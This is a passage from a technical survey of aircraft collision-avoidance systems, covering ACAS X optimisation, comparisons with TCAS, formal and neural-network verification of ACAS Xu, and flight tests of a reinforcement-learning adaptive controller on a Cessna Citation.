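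| Also requiring the priority aircraft to respect an earlier choice by the other | 0.59% |
| Also with the remaining added costs, including limits on reversals | 0.33% |
| TCAS | 0.88% |

Without coordination, the optimised table did much worse than TCAS. The coordination rules and other added costs reduced its risk by a factor of 15, so they contributed as much to the final result as the optimisation did. ACAS X also worked well with TCAS on the other aircraft, with a risk ratio of 0.29% or 0.37% depending on which had priority. These differences may be due to chance, because if all encounters had equal weight, the probabilities would correspond to only about ten near collisions in a million runs.

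### Safety and alert rates against TCAS

The first comparisons greatly overstated the advantage of dynamic programming. In a million simplified encounters, Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos counted 2 near collisions with their logic and 101 with TCAS. However, they generated these encounters with the same random model they had used to calculate the table, and the simulated sensors were perfect. They called for tests with more realistic encounters.

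Holland and colleagues later compared ACAS X with TCAS on millions of encounters from a model based on nine months of US radar data, and included sensor errors. The risk ratio was 1.48% for ACAS X and 3.60% for TCAS. The advantage of ACAS X was still large, but it had shrunk from a factor of 50 to 2.4. More than half of the remaining risk with ACAS X came from near collisions that would not have happened without it, for example because an advisory moved an aircraft into the intruder's path.

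To compare alerts, the team replayed more than 100,000 real encounters recorded around busy US airports. They report a 59% reduction in alerts in their abstract and summary table but 50% in the text. Disruptive alerts, which make a pilot climb or descend, fell by 28%. When two level aircraft approach head-on, 500 ft apart in altitude, TCAS always alerts and ACAS X does not.

This comparison may favour ACAS X, because the recordings come from a programme that monitors TCAS advisories and so would leave out encounters in which only ACAS X would alert. But the tests by Asmar and Kochenderfer suggest that such encounters are rare. At least one system alerted in 53.2% of encounters when both aircraft had TCAS, and in 53.4% when one had TCAS and the other ACAS X. If ACAS X often alerted when TCAS didn't, the second figure would be noticeably higher. When both aircraft had ACAS X, at least one system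 alerted in only 28.4% of encounters.

The FAA scheduled a flight test with twelve encounter scenarios for August 2013 and a second test, with new surveillance equipment, for 2015. Such tests can show that the equipment works in real aircraft and that the simulations are realistic, but they cannot confirm a risk ratio of 1.48%. Even showing that the ratio is below 1.5% would take about 200 encounters without a failure, all of which would have ended in near collisions without the system.

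### Pilots who respond late or not at all

ACAS X only advises the pilot, so its safety depends on how the pilot responds. In *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models*, Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer compared logic designed for a punctual pilot with logic designed for a variable one. The punctual pilot always responds to the first advisory after five seconds. The variable pilot starts to respond with probability 1/6 in each second. This pilot's average delay is also five seconds, but there is a 16% chance of no response after ten opportunities.

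They tested each design in half a million encounters based on radar data.

| Logic | Near collisions per 100,000 encounters, punctual pilot | Near collisions per 100,000 encounters, variable pilot | Encounters with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for a punctual pilot | 5.8 | 14.0 | 11.5% |
| Designed for a variable pilot | 5.9 | 7.2 | 12.9% |
| TCAS | 11.3 | 26.9 | 47.5% |

Designing the system for a pilot who always responds on time more than doubled the risk when the pilot's timing varied. Accounting for this variation in the design removed most of the increase but led to slightly more alerts.

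The system cannot directly observe whether the pilot is following an advisory, so it estimates the probability from the aircraft's vertical speed and updates it every second using Bayes' rule. The estimate can be slow to adjust. In one simulated encounter, it took ten seconds to reach 0.95 after the pilot began to respond.

Ignoring the advisory altogether is more dangerous, especially when the other aircraft depends on a coordinated response. Asmar and Kochenderfer tested this case with the same system on both aircraft.

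| Pilot behaviour | Risk ratio, TCAS | Risk ratio, ACAS X |
|---|---|---|
| Both respond normally | 0.88% | 0.33% |
| One responds two seconds late | 1.15% to 1.25% | 0.74% to 0.80% |
| Pilot of the priority aircraft does not respond | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| Pilot of the other aircraft does not respond | 5.1% | 2.9% |

ACAS X was safer in every row, but its risk increased more than tenfold when the priority pilot did nothing. If the priority pilot did nothing in one encounter out of ten, the average risk ratio would be about 0.67%, twice the ratio when pilots always respond.

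One of the added costs makes this problem slightly worse. For ten seconds after a conflicting message from the other aircraft, it prevents the priority aircraft from reversing its advisory if the two aircraft are within 200 ft vertically. This gives the sensors time to detect the other aircraft's manoeuvre and reduces the risk ratio from 0.59% to 0.33% when both pilots respond. But if the other pilot ignores the advisory, the risk ratio rises from 2.5% to 2.9%, because the priority aircraft may then need to reverse. On these figures, the restriction improves safety unless more than about 40% of the other pilots fail to respond.

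### Checking 649 billion situations

Simulation can miss rare combinations of position and speed. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues looked for them in a later version of the table for airliners. They used formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to cover every case within a model.

The researchers first derived formulas for the safe region of each advisory, the positions and speeds from which following the advisory cannot lead to a near collision. They proved these formulas correct with KeYmaera, a program that checks proofs about moving systems. A computer could then test each entry in the table with simple arithmetic, without simulating flights.

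The table had two parts, with 698,819 horizontal points and about 38 million vertical ones. Storing them separately kept the table small, but the advisory depends on both parts, so the team had to check every combination of a horizontal and a vertical situation, 648,591,384,375 in total.

If the pilot responded after three seconds, about 15.2 billion of these situations, or 2.3%, were counterexamples. In each one, the advisory from ACAS X was not provably safe, but another advisory was. The remaining 97.7% include situations in which no advisory could guarantee safety. An immediate response gave slightly more counterexamples, 2.4%, possibly because a faster pilot can escape from more situations, so there are more in which ACAS X could give an unsafe advisory when a safe one exists.

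In one counterexample, the pilot's aircraft is climbing at 3,000 ft/min. The intruder is 1,200 ft higher, 4,000 ft away horizontally and descending at the same rate. The horizontal distance shrinks by 180 ft per second and reaches zero after about 22 seconds. If neither aircraft changes course, they pass through the same altitude well before then and are about 1,020 ft apart vertically when the horizontal distance reaches zero. But ACAS X advises the pilot not to climb. The pilot's aircraft levels off about 155 ft above its starting altitude, and the intruder passes only 67 ft below it.

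The main cause was a poor estimate of the horizontal timing, and the developers began improving that part of the system. In another counterexample, an intruder 1,000 ft above and 150 ft away horizontally is descending at 3,000 ft/min, and ACAS X issues no advisory. If the pilot climbs during the next second, even an immediate instruction to descend comes too late.

The 2.3% figure weights every grid point equally, including extreme situations that aircraft rarely encounter, so it is not a probability of failure. The proof also requires an advisory to remain safe indefinitely, so the figure includes some cases that ACAS X would correct with a later advisory.

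However, the proof assumes perfect sensors, a pilot who doesn't turn, and an intruder that flies in a straight line at constant speed and has no collision avoidance system. It ignores the costs added in flight and covers only the grid points. Between those points, interpolation can select an advisory that is not the best choice at any neighbouring point.

Jeannin and colleagues suggest three ways to use the safe regions in ACAS X itself. Engineers could penalise unsafe advisories when calculating the table or during flight. They could also check each final advisory against the safe region and replace it if it is unsafe, which would make the proof the basis of a safety filter.

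### Tuning a rule that people already trust

An engineer can read the rules of TCAS, but a table of millions of numbers is harder to understand. Kochenderfer and colleagues warned in 2010 that certification would require confidence in the method that produced the table, as well as tests of the result. *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone, 2016) proposes a more limited role for dynamic programming, in which a simple, trusted rule steers the aircraft and the computed policy adjusts just one setting of that rule.

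The rule assumes that the intruder will hold its course and evaluates a range of headings for the drone. It chooses the heading that points most nearly toward the destination while keeping the two aircraft at least a distance D apart. If no heading achieves this, it chooses one that keeps them as far apart as possible. A large fixed D allows for unexpected turns by the intruder but causes many needless detours. The policy instead selects a value of D from 500 to 2,000 ft at each step, depending on the positions and headings of the two aircraft.

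Sunberg and colleagues had six continuous variables to cover, so they approximated the value function with a weighted sum of 1,813 features. Most of these features are points on two smaller grids, one for the drone's position relative to the intruder and one for its position relative to the destination.

With all three controllers set to a risk ratio of 5%, the rule with a fixed D caused 31% more detours than a policy that controlled the drone directly. Letting dynamic programming adjust D reduced the rule's detours by about 10%, but using a rule that people can understand still led to 18% more detours than direct control.

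That trade-off may earn less trust than Sunberg and colleagues hope. They argue that regulators who trust the rule for a range of settings should also trust it when the setting varies within that range. But a rule could be safe for every fixed value of D and still behave badly if D changes repeatedly, for example by making the aircraft turn back and forth. The certification evidence would therefore have to cover changes in D during an encounter. The test also assumed perfect sensors, constant speeds, no changes of altitude, and an intruder that followed the same random model used to compute the policy.

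### The ACAS X family and its standards

Holland and colleagues describe four planned versions of ACAS X, each with its own tables or sensors:

- ACAS Xa is the general replacement for TCAS.
- ACAS Xo is for special operations, such as approaches to closely spaced parallel runways.
- ACAS Xu is for unmanned aircraft.
- ACAS Xp is for light aircraft and helicopters, and relies on position reports broadcast by other aircraft.

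RTCA, the US organisation that develops avionics standards, published a standard for ACAS Xa and Xo in 2018 and one for ACAS Xu in 2020. Manufacturers can use a standard to build equipment and apply for approval, but its publication is not evidence of how many aircraft carry that equipment. The studies above all predate these standards, so they provide no data on how widely airlines use ACAS X in 2026 or how well it performs in service. Their risk ratios come from simulations of development versions.

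## Replacing the collision-avoidance table with neural networks

ACAS Xu can advise the remote pilot of an unmanned aircraft to turn, and its table for turns is much larger than the tables for airliners. A turn changes the horizontal geometry of an encounter, so the table has to cover distance, angles and speeds together. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, describe a grid of 120 million points over seven variables: the distance to the intruder, its direction, its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. At each point, the table holds a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", and weak (1.5 degrees per second) and strong (3 degrees per second) turns to the left and right.

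That makes 600 million numbers, which take up more than 2 GB even after engineers thinned the table by a factor of 180, from hundreds of gigabytes. A modern computer can easily hold 2 GB, but certifying new aircraft hardware is slow and expensive, so the team wanted a version that would run on older equipment and aimed for less than 120 MB. Memory is still scarce in avionics. The latest variants of GE Aerospace's flight management computer have 512 MB, according to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026).

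### Training a network to copy the table

Julian and colleagues replaced the table with a neural network of about 600,000 adjustable numbers, which takes up only 2.4 MB. The network takes the seven variables as input and produces five scores. It has six layers of rectified linear units (ReLUs) between the input and the output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, then outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise.

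The training is supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, because dynamic programming has already found the policy and the network is meant to be a compressed copy of it. For each grid point, the program compares the network's scores with those in the table and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Training involves no trial advisories, rewards or simulated flights.

A network that copies the table's scores accurately on average can still choose a different advisory, because a small error can change which one scores highest. Suppose the table gives 10.0 for a weak left turn and 9.6 for a strong one, and the advisory with the highest score is selected. One network gives 9.7 and 9.8, and another gives 10.3 and 9.4. Both have a total squared error of 0.13, but the first changes the advisory to a strong left turn.

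Julian and colleagues therefore used an asymmetric loss, a measure of error that penalises mistakes more heavily when they could change the advisory. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, give a later version. For an error e and five advisories, the penalty is

160 × (e² + |e|) if the best advisory's score is too low,

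40 × (e² + |e|) if another advisory's score is too high,

e² otherwise.

The first network in the example now has a loss of 72, while the second network's loss is still 0.13. The penalty for the best advisory is four times as large because each best advisory has four alternatives.

Trained with ordinary squared error, the network of Julian and colleagues kept 72% to 74% of the table's turning advisories. The asymmetric loss raised this to between 90% and 94%. The network's advisory differed from the table's at 2.02% of all grid points, or about 2.4 million. Decision trees, the best alternative the team found, still got more than 6% of advisories wrong at 100 MB.

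The team trained the network to output a score for each advisory rather than only the best advisory, because the onboard system needs the scores to weigh an intruder's possible positions and to deal with several intruders.

### Does the copy fly as safely as the table?

In 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had 1.27 near mid-air collisions per 10,000, compared with 1.55 for the table. However, it took 50 times as long to compute an advisory. Julian and colleagues then trained 45 smaller networks, one for each combination of nine times to loss of vertical separation and five previous advisories. Only one runs at a time, which made the system slightly faster than the table.

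They compared successive versions with an updated table in ten million encounters.

| System | Near collisions per million encounters | Alerts | Reversals | Alerts interrupted by "clear of conflict" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 147.2 | 67.1% | 2.70% | 9.69% |
| 45 networks, first version | 184.6 | 56.7% | 4.75% | 7.01% |
| After removing a jump in the scores | 156.4 | 61.0% | 4.35% | 7.54% |
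| Also trained with in-flight costs | 145.1 | 65.1% | 3.14% | 8.01% |

The first version of the network led to 25% more near collisions than the table. One cause was a penalty for ending an alert too early, which made the scores jump at the edge of a region. This kind of network is a continuous function and represents such jumps badly, so the team removed the penalty from the training data and had the onboard program add it back.

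The asymmetric loss also tends to widen the gap between the best score and the rest, so the extra costs that ACAS Xu adds in flight changed the advisory less often than they should have. The team solved this problem by computing the best advisory with those costs included and using it in the loss.

The final network had slightly fewer near collisions than the table, but the difference is only about 21 in ten million encounters and could be chance. The network can still do better than the table it copies in some encounters, because its scores change smoothly between grid points while the table uses the scores of the nearest one. In one simulated encounter, this led to an alert seven seconds earlier that prevented a near collision. The team revised the training after seeing simulation results, so a new set of encounters would have made a fairer final test.

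### Proving a property of a network

An engineer can check a table entry by entry, as Jeannin and colleagues did for the airliner version. Because ACAS Xu uses the nearest grid point, each lookup returns an entry that someone could have checked. A network also computes scores for all the distances, angles and speeds between grid points. Even if it agrees with the table at two neighbouring points, it may give a different advisory between them. Simulation can test only a sample of these inputs.

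Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced a program that can check all the inputs in a given range. They tested ten properties on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each. One property says that a distant intruder must not trigger a turn. It applies when:

- the intruder is 36,000 to 60,760 ft away, between 40° and 180° to the left of the drone's nose;
- its heading is within 0.6° of the opposite of the drone's;
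- the drone flies at 900 to 1,200 ft/s and the intruder at 600 to 1,200 ft/s;
- the previous advisory was a strong left turn, and the aircraft will lose vertical separation in 20 seconds.

The network must advise "clear of conflict" in all these cases. A program called a solver searches this range for an input that gives another advisory a better score. If the solver shows that none exists, the property holds throughout the range.

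The ReLUs make the search difficult because their output has a kink at zero, so the solver splits a unit into two linear cases. For example, suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and one unit, which computes 2x − 1 and replaces negative values with zero. The network outputs 3 minus the unit's value, and the property to prove is that this output never falls below 2.

1. If x is at least 0.5, the unit is active and its value is 2x − 1. This is at most 1, so the output is at least 2.
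2. If x is below 0.5, the unit is inactive and its value is 0, so the output is 3.

The property holds in both cases, so it holds for every x. Once the solver has chosen a case for every unit in a larger network, the network is linear, and a linear program can check the property for that combination of cases. But 300 units have 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90.

Reluplex avoids most splits by letting units temporarily break the ReLU rule while it looks for a violation. It repairs these units one at a time and splits a unit only after five repairs. It also calculates the range of each unit's weighted sum. If the sum must lie between 2 and 5, for example, the unit is always active and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about 10% of the units was often enough to settle all the others. The proof for the distant intruder took 88,520 splits and 5.5 hours.

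| Property | Networks | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" stays within a limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 h |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst advisory | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 h |
| Intruder close ahead and approaching: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 7.8 h |
| Intruder close ahead and moving away more slowly than the drone: not "clear of conflict" | 42 | All proved | 3.5 h |
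| Large vertical separation: no strong turn | 1 | Timed out | – |
| Large vertical separation after a weak left turn: "clear of conflict" or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 h |
| Distant intruder (two properties) or nearby intruder (two properties): a specified advisory | 4 | All proved | 5.4 to 50 h each |

In total, Katz and colleagues proved 130 of 171 cases, found violations in 36 and ran out of time in 5. They later judged 35 of the violations acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away, so the error was in the property rather than the network. The remaining violation was a real disagreement with the table that had also appeared in simulations, and the team planned to retrain the network. The property that timed out was the broadest of the ten, covering every distance, direction and speed.

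Some of the properties have little bearing on avoiding collisions. One requires a strong right turn when the intruder is 250 to 400 ft away and the aircraft have no vertical separation left, which is already a near mid-air collision by the usual definition.

### Faster solvers on the same networks

These networks have since become a standard test for verification programs. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) used the same ten properties and applied the first four to all 45 networks, for a total of 186 cases. Each program had 116 seconds per case, although some of the original proofs had taken days. The organisers chose this limit to fit all the cases into six hours, so it doesn't by itself show that the programs solved them all.

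Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) ranked 13 programs in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower bounds for many units at once on a graphics processor and splits units when the bounds are too loose. The ranking combines results from many kinds of network, so it doesn't measure performance on ACAS Xu alone.

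A yes-or-no answer can also be unhelpful, as with the 35 acceptable violations. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) instead calculates upper and lower bounds on the probability that a random input violates a property. On ACAS Xu networks, its bounds were mostly tighter than those of an earlier program, and computing times were similar. The bounds depend on the assumed input distribution.

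### Following the aircraft and the network together

Proving all of these properties wouldn't show that a flight is safe. Each property covers one output of one network, but the system issues a new advisory every second, and each advisory changes the next input. A left turn followed by a right turn could put a drone back on its original course, even if each turn looks reasonable by itself. For this reason, Julian and Kochenderfer call input-output properties "only sanity checks".

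Closed-loop analysis follows the network and the aircraft together over time. Julian and Kochenderfer applied it to HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS, two simplified open-source systems modelled on early versions of ACAS Xu and ACAS Xa. Their method divides the possible states into small cells and repeats two steps:

1. A solver finds every advisory that the network could give somewhere in a cell.
2. For each of these advisories, the program finds all the cells that the aircraft could reach one second later, within set limits on how sharply they turn or accelerate.

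If no sequence of cells leads to a near collision, the system is safe within the model. A predicted collision may be a false alarm, because the method allows every advisory in a cell to occur anywhere in that cell, and so includes some flights that couldn't happen.

Julian and Kochenderfer proved both systems safe under their original limits on the aircraft's movements, but found possible collisions when they relaxed those limits. The method can also account for pilot delay and sensor errors. However, in HorizontalCAS the drone always flew at 200 ft/s and the intruder at 185 ft/s, and the VerticalCAS analysis covered only intruders in level flight.

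In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the 45 ACAS Xu networks over their full range of speeds. They assumed favourable conditions, with perfect sensors, immediate turns and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. Their program rounds each state to a grid before running the network, so it has only a finite number of inputs to check. It then works backwards from every possible near collision to check whether any normal starting position could lead to it.

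The program usually found a collision within a minute. Bak and Tran replayed the flights without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one case, a slow drone began turning as soon as a fast intruder came into range but couldn't get out of the way. In another, the drone was already moving clear of an intruder's path when the network turned it back into danger. The replays tested only the networks, not the table they copied, so some of the failures may come from the table itself rather than from compressing it.

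Another collision may have a simpler cause in the way angles are encoded. The network switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn just as the direction to the intruder passed from −180° to 180°. These are the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of its input range. Christensen and colleagues suggest replacing each angle with its sine and cosine, which would remove this jump in the input.

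Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe when the drone flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, after checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. Those speeds are faster than airliners cruise and far beyond the speed of most drones. At 964 ft/s, they found a collision in the original system. The proof also checks for collisions only once a second, so two aircraft closing at 2,000 ft/s could cross the whole 1,000-ft-wide danger zone between checks.

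Random simulation missed many of these failures. For aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 collisions on average. When the vertical separation was changing, the average was 0.07, so about 93% of tests of that size would have found none.

Instead of tracing flights, *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) checks that the network always follows a proven rule for which advisories are safe in each state, like the safe regions of Jeannin and colleagues. The resulting proof holds for unlimited flight time. For level flight, the method took about 20 minutes each to prove two vertical collision-avoidance networks safe, but it found that another could dangerously reverse a climb into a descent. Closed-loop analysis remains difficult in general. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports that programs either analyse the network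 and the vehicle's motion separately, which makes the results hard to combine, or analyse both at once, using methods that handle networks less well.

### When rounding breaks a proof

Most verification programs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a computer rounds after each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 in double-precision arithmetic. If the computer adds first, it rounds away the 1 and gets 0. If it subtracts first, it gets 1. Two computers that add the same numbers in a different order can therefore get different scores from the same network.

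Rounding errors are usually tiny, but they matter when two advisories have nearly equal scores. Suppose a solver proves that "clear of conflict" always beats a strong turn by at least 0.01. If rounding can't change the difference between their scores by more than 0.001, the proof also holds on the aircraft. If the solver proves only that the difference is positive, rounding could reverse it. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), rounding errors are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that existing programs produce. The paper describes a few studies that verify the network's actual code, usually in C.

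The solver's arithmetic can also be wrong. Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed and corrected its equations when the accumulated error exceeded 0.000001. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this didn't guarantee a correct result, so there is a small chance that some of their 130 proofs are wrong. Bak and Tran avoided the problem by running the network on each rounded input, but their results apply to the aircraft only if its computer produces the same outputs.

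Ladner and colleagues changed the 2026 competition rules because of rounding. Earlier competitions had accepted counterexamples that slightly broke a property's limits, so one program could prove a property while another claimed to disprove it with an input just outside the permitted range. Inputs must now meet the limits exactly. If an output misses its limit by no more than 0.0001, the program still gets full points, but the result doesn't count as evidence against another program's proof.

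### Keeping a small table for the mistakes

Engineers can correct a network's mistakes with a lookup table instead of proving that the network is correct. Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) call the combination of network and table a Safety Net. They run the network at every grid point of HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS and, wherever it is wrong, store the correct advisory in a small table. In flight, the system checks the table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry.

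In the best designs, the networks got at least 97% of the points right. The combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for HorizontalCAS and more than ten times smaller for VerticalCAS. It matches the table at every grid point, but between grid points it does so only if it first rounds its inputs to the grid. An earlier Safety Net for ACAS Xu used solvers to check whole regions between grid points, but only for fixed speeds and aircraft with no vertical separation.

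The best designs learn only which advisory is best and discard the scores that the full ACAS X system needs. The full system's tables are up to 10,000 times larger than the two in this study.

The table can also be compressed without a neural network. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) represents it as a graph of yes-or-no tests that gives exactly the same advisories. To check that a slower intruder approaching from behind never causes an alert, the program searches for any state that fits this description and does cause one. The search can compare variables directly, such as the two aircraft's speeds, which is harder with methods that give each variable a separate range.

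### Setting the limits of use

Every proof and test in this section covers a limited range of conditions. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define such a range, called the operational design domain, for the learned component. This definition is more detailed than the description of where the whole aircraft system will operate, because developers also use it to choose training data and check whether the data cover the expected conditions.

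EASA doesn't prescribe a method for this. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* and apply it to PYCASX, a neural-network version of ACAS X. They first describe the users and their tasks, then describe the operating environment, and then break the system into functions. They use these to derive the range and distribution of each variable the learned component needs, and finally choose the network's inputs. Their preprint reports a more detailed domain than earlier studies of the same problem. The added detail makes gaps easier to find but doesn't show that the network is safe throughout the domain.

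The 2026 Safety Net study takes its ranges from the ACAS X standards and the open-source programs. For HorizontalCAS, the intruder can be up to 56,000 ft away in any direction. Both aircraft always fly at 200 ft/s (about 118 knots), although the standards allow up to 600 knots. The study also assumes that every aircraft broadcasts its position and that the two aircraft don't coordinate their manoeuvres.

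*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) instead derives the domain from recorded data. It uses HorizontalCAS and VerticalCAS as test cases because the standards already define the correct conditions to compare its results with.

A domain can also exclude conditions in which a system is known to fail. But limiting the ACAS Xu networks to the conditions covered by the closed-loop proofs would leave a very narrow domain. Bak and Tran proved the rounded system safe for drones at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, and for a drone at a fixed 200 ft/s with an intruder at a fixed 185 ft/s. A drone flying at 300 ft/s is within the networks' training range but is not covered by either proof.

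## A controller that learns in flight on a Cessna Citation

Researchers at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) and DLR have flown a controller that keeps learning in the air, unlike the ACAS Xu networks, which do not change once installed. Their test aircraft, PH-LAB, is a Cessna Citation II business jet. The controller adjusts how fast the aircraft pitches and rolls so that it can follow a planned trajectory, but does not choose the route. If ice or a damaged control surface changes how the aircraft responds, it may be unable to follow even a good route until control is restored. The researchers hope that learning can restore it.

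*Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes the flights as the world's first demonstration of an online RL flight control system on an aircraft in the CS-25 class, EASA's category for large aeroplanes. "Online" means the controller learns during the flight, unlike the agents flown on an F-16, which had trained in simulators. Controllers that adjust themselves in flight date back to the X-15 rocket plane of the 1960s, so the novelty is using RL on this class of aircraft.

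### From recent measurements to the next command

The method is called incremental approximate dynamic programming (iADP). Konatala, van Kampen and Looye, in *Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, had already designed a version for PH-LAB. In a simplified version with one variable, x is the error in pitch rate, δ is the elevator deflection, and Δδ is the change in deflection since the last time step. The program repeats four steps:

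1. It fits a local model to recent measurements: the next change in x equals F × the last change in x + G × Δδ. F describes how the aircraft moves by itself, and G describes how strongly the elevator acts on it.
2. It updates the cost-to-go, an estimate of all future costs from the present state. The method assumes that this cost has the form P × x², so the program only has to learn P. The estimate should satisfy P x_t² = Q x_t² + R δ_t² + γ P x_(t+1)², where Q penalises the error, R penalises the deflection, and the discount factor γ reduces the weight of later costs.
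3. It uses the model to find the Δδ that makes the right-hand side as small as possible.
4. It moves the elevator by that amount, measures the result and starts again.

The second step is the backward step of dynamic programming, but it uses a formula instead of the table. On PH-LAB, the program ran steps 1 and 3 a thousand times per second and step 2 twenty times per second.

### An elevator that loses half its effect

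Suppose the nose is rising 2°/s too fast and the elevator is at neutral. If the error was steady until now, the third step gives

Δδ = −γPG x / (R + γPG²).

When R = 1, γP = 10 and G = −1, the program commands 20/11, or about 1.82°, of elevator, and each degree reduces the pitch rate by 1°/s. If damage halves the elevator's effect, the true G becomes −0.5 and the same command removes less than half of the error. Once the program has learned the new G, it commands 10/3.5, or about 2.86°.

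| | Elevator command | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 1.82° | 0.18°/s |
| Damaged, before learning | 1.82° | 1.09°/s |
| Damaged, after learning G | 2.86° | 0.57°/s |

The gain, in degrees of elevator per unit of error, rises from 0.91 to 1.43. It would double if R were zero, but the penalty on deflection limits the increase. The second step raises P a little, because removing errors now incurs a larger penalty, and the gain rises slightly further.

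If the program learns the wrong sign in this example, estimating +1 when the true value is −1, it moves the elevator 1.82° the wrong way, and the error grows from 2 to 3.82°/s.

### What makes the learning fast

A quadratic cost function of three variables has six coefficients, while a grid with 100 points per variable has a million entries. A few seconds of flight data can therefore be enough to estimate the quadratic function. The quadratic form also lets the controller choose each command with a short calculation instead of a search, which matters because the flight computer had at most one millisecond per step. Konatala and colleagues note that neural networks could represent more complicated cost functions but would need more data and computing.

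A quadratic rises smoothly and equally on both sides of its minimum, so it cannot represent a boundary such as the angle at which a wing stalls. The cost measures how well the aircraft follows a command, but does not include the probability of staying safe. Future costs also have little influence, because with the nominal discount factor of 0.4, a cost five steps away counts for about 1% of its full value.

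The local model is valid only near the current flight condition, and the learned cost leaves out airspeed and altitude. Because the controller follows rates rather than angles, it can leave the aircraft tilted at the end of a manoeuvre. An outer control loop would have to correct the angle before a planner could use the system to follow a path.

### Preparing the aircraft

*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team cleared the controller for flight. They first ran it on a detailed simulation of the Citation, then replaced the original program with the C code intended for the aircraft. They also planned to connect the flight computer to a simulated aircraft, but could not convert the model to the required form in time.

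The remaining ground tests used the real aircraft while it was parked. Such tests can show that the elevator moves in the right direction and that the calculations finish on time, but they can't test the learning, because a parked aircraft doesn't pitch or roll when its control surfaces move.

The team tested the parts one by one in flight, starting with the local model. They checked the model's estimates after landing before letting the controller act on them. Before each trial, pilots trimmed the aircraft and set the flaps and landing gear. A program generated the pitch and roll commands, and the controller handled one axis at a time while the other control surfaces stayed at their trimmed positions.

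One laptop let an engineer engage, disengage or reset the controller. Another showed live data, including a "watchdog" that compared the model's predictions with the measured motion. Konatala and colleagues give no numerical limit on the controller's authority and no threshold for automatic disengagement. As they describe it, the people on board decided when to intervene. They mention limits on the speed and size of the commands only as possible additions to the algorithm.

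### Thirty-six trials

The trials took place at 91 to 106 m/s (about 177 to 206 knots) and at altitudes of 2,000 to 3,650 m. Each began with 20 to 25 seconds of preset control movements, which gave the program data for its first model. In sequential learning, the program then froze the model, trained the controller, froze that too and tested it. In continuous learning, all the steps ran at the same time after the initial movements.

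| Trials | Learning | Number | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Sequential | 8 | 4 |
| August 2023, first two | Sequential | 2 | 1 |
| August 2023, remaining | Continuous | 11 | 0 |
| December 2023, same flap and gear setting throughout | Continuous | 9 | 0 |
| December 2023, setting changed during the trial | Continuous | 6 | 2 |

Continuous learning did much better, although the team had also improved the test signals and timing by then. Twenty trials without a failure at a fixed setting are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%, at 95% confidence. The team also defined failure loosely. It graded each trial on whether the response matched the design specifications, using descriptions such as "decent tracking", and counted some oscillating responses as successes. It did not verify the requirement for overshoot, response time and steady error.

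In the first successful trial, the elevator moved in a standard test pattern for 20 seconds. The controller trained for the next 40 seconds and then followed a pitch-rate command for another 40. The program discarded everything it had learned after each trial, so every success started without a model of the aircraft. But the engineers had used a simulation of the same Citation to tune the settings that govern learning, such as Q and γ. For an aircraft they had never modelled, they would need another way to choose them.

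### Wrong signs and lost level flight

Two of the five sequential failures came from the error in the example above. The program estimated that the elevator acted in the opposite direction, froze this estimate and passed it to the training phase. The controller then commanded the aircraft the wrong way, and an abnormal elevator command took the aircraft out of normal flight.

Konatala and colleagues suspect sensor noise and delays. This is plausible given the nominal settings, under which the program halves the weight of a measurement after about 170 steps, or 0.17 seconds. In that time, the vane that measures the angle of attack supplies only about 17 new readings. Its estimated delay is 0.1 seconds, compared with 0.015 seconds for the sensor that measures rotation rates. Filtering may reduce this mismatch, but the program still has to infer cause and effect from a very short record. The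 team had no accurate sensor models, which made it hard to check for this problem in simulation.

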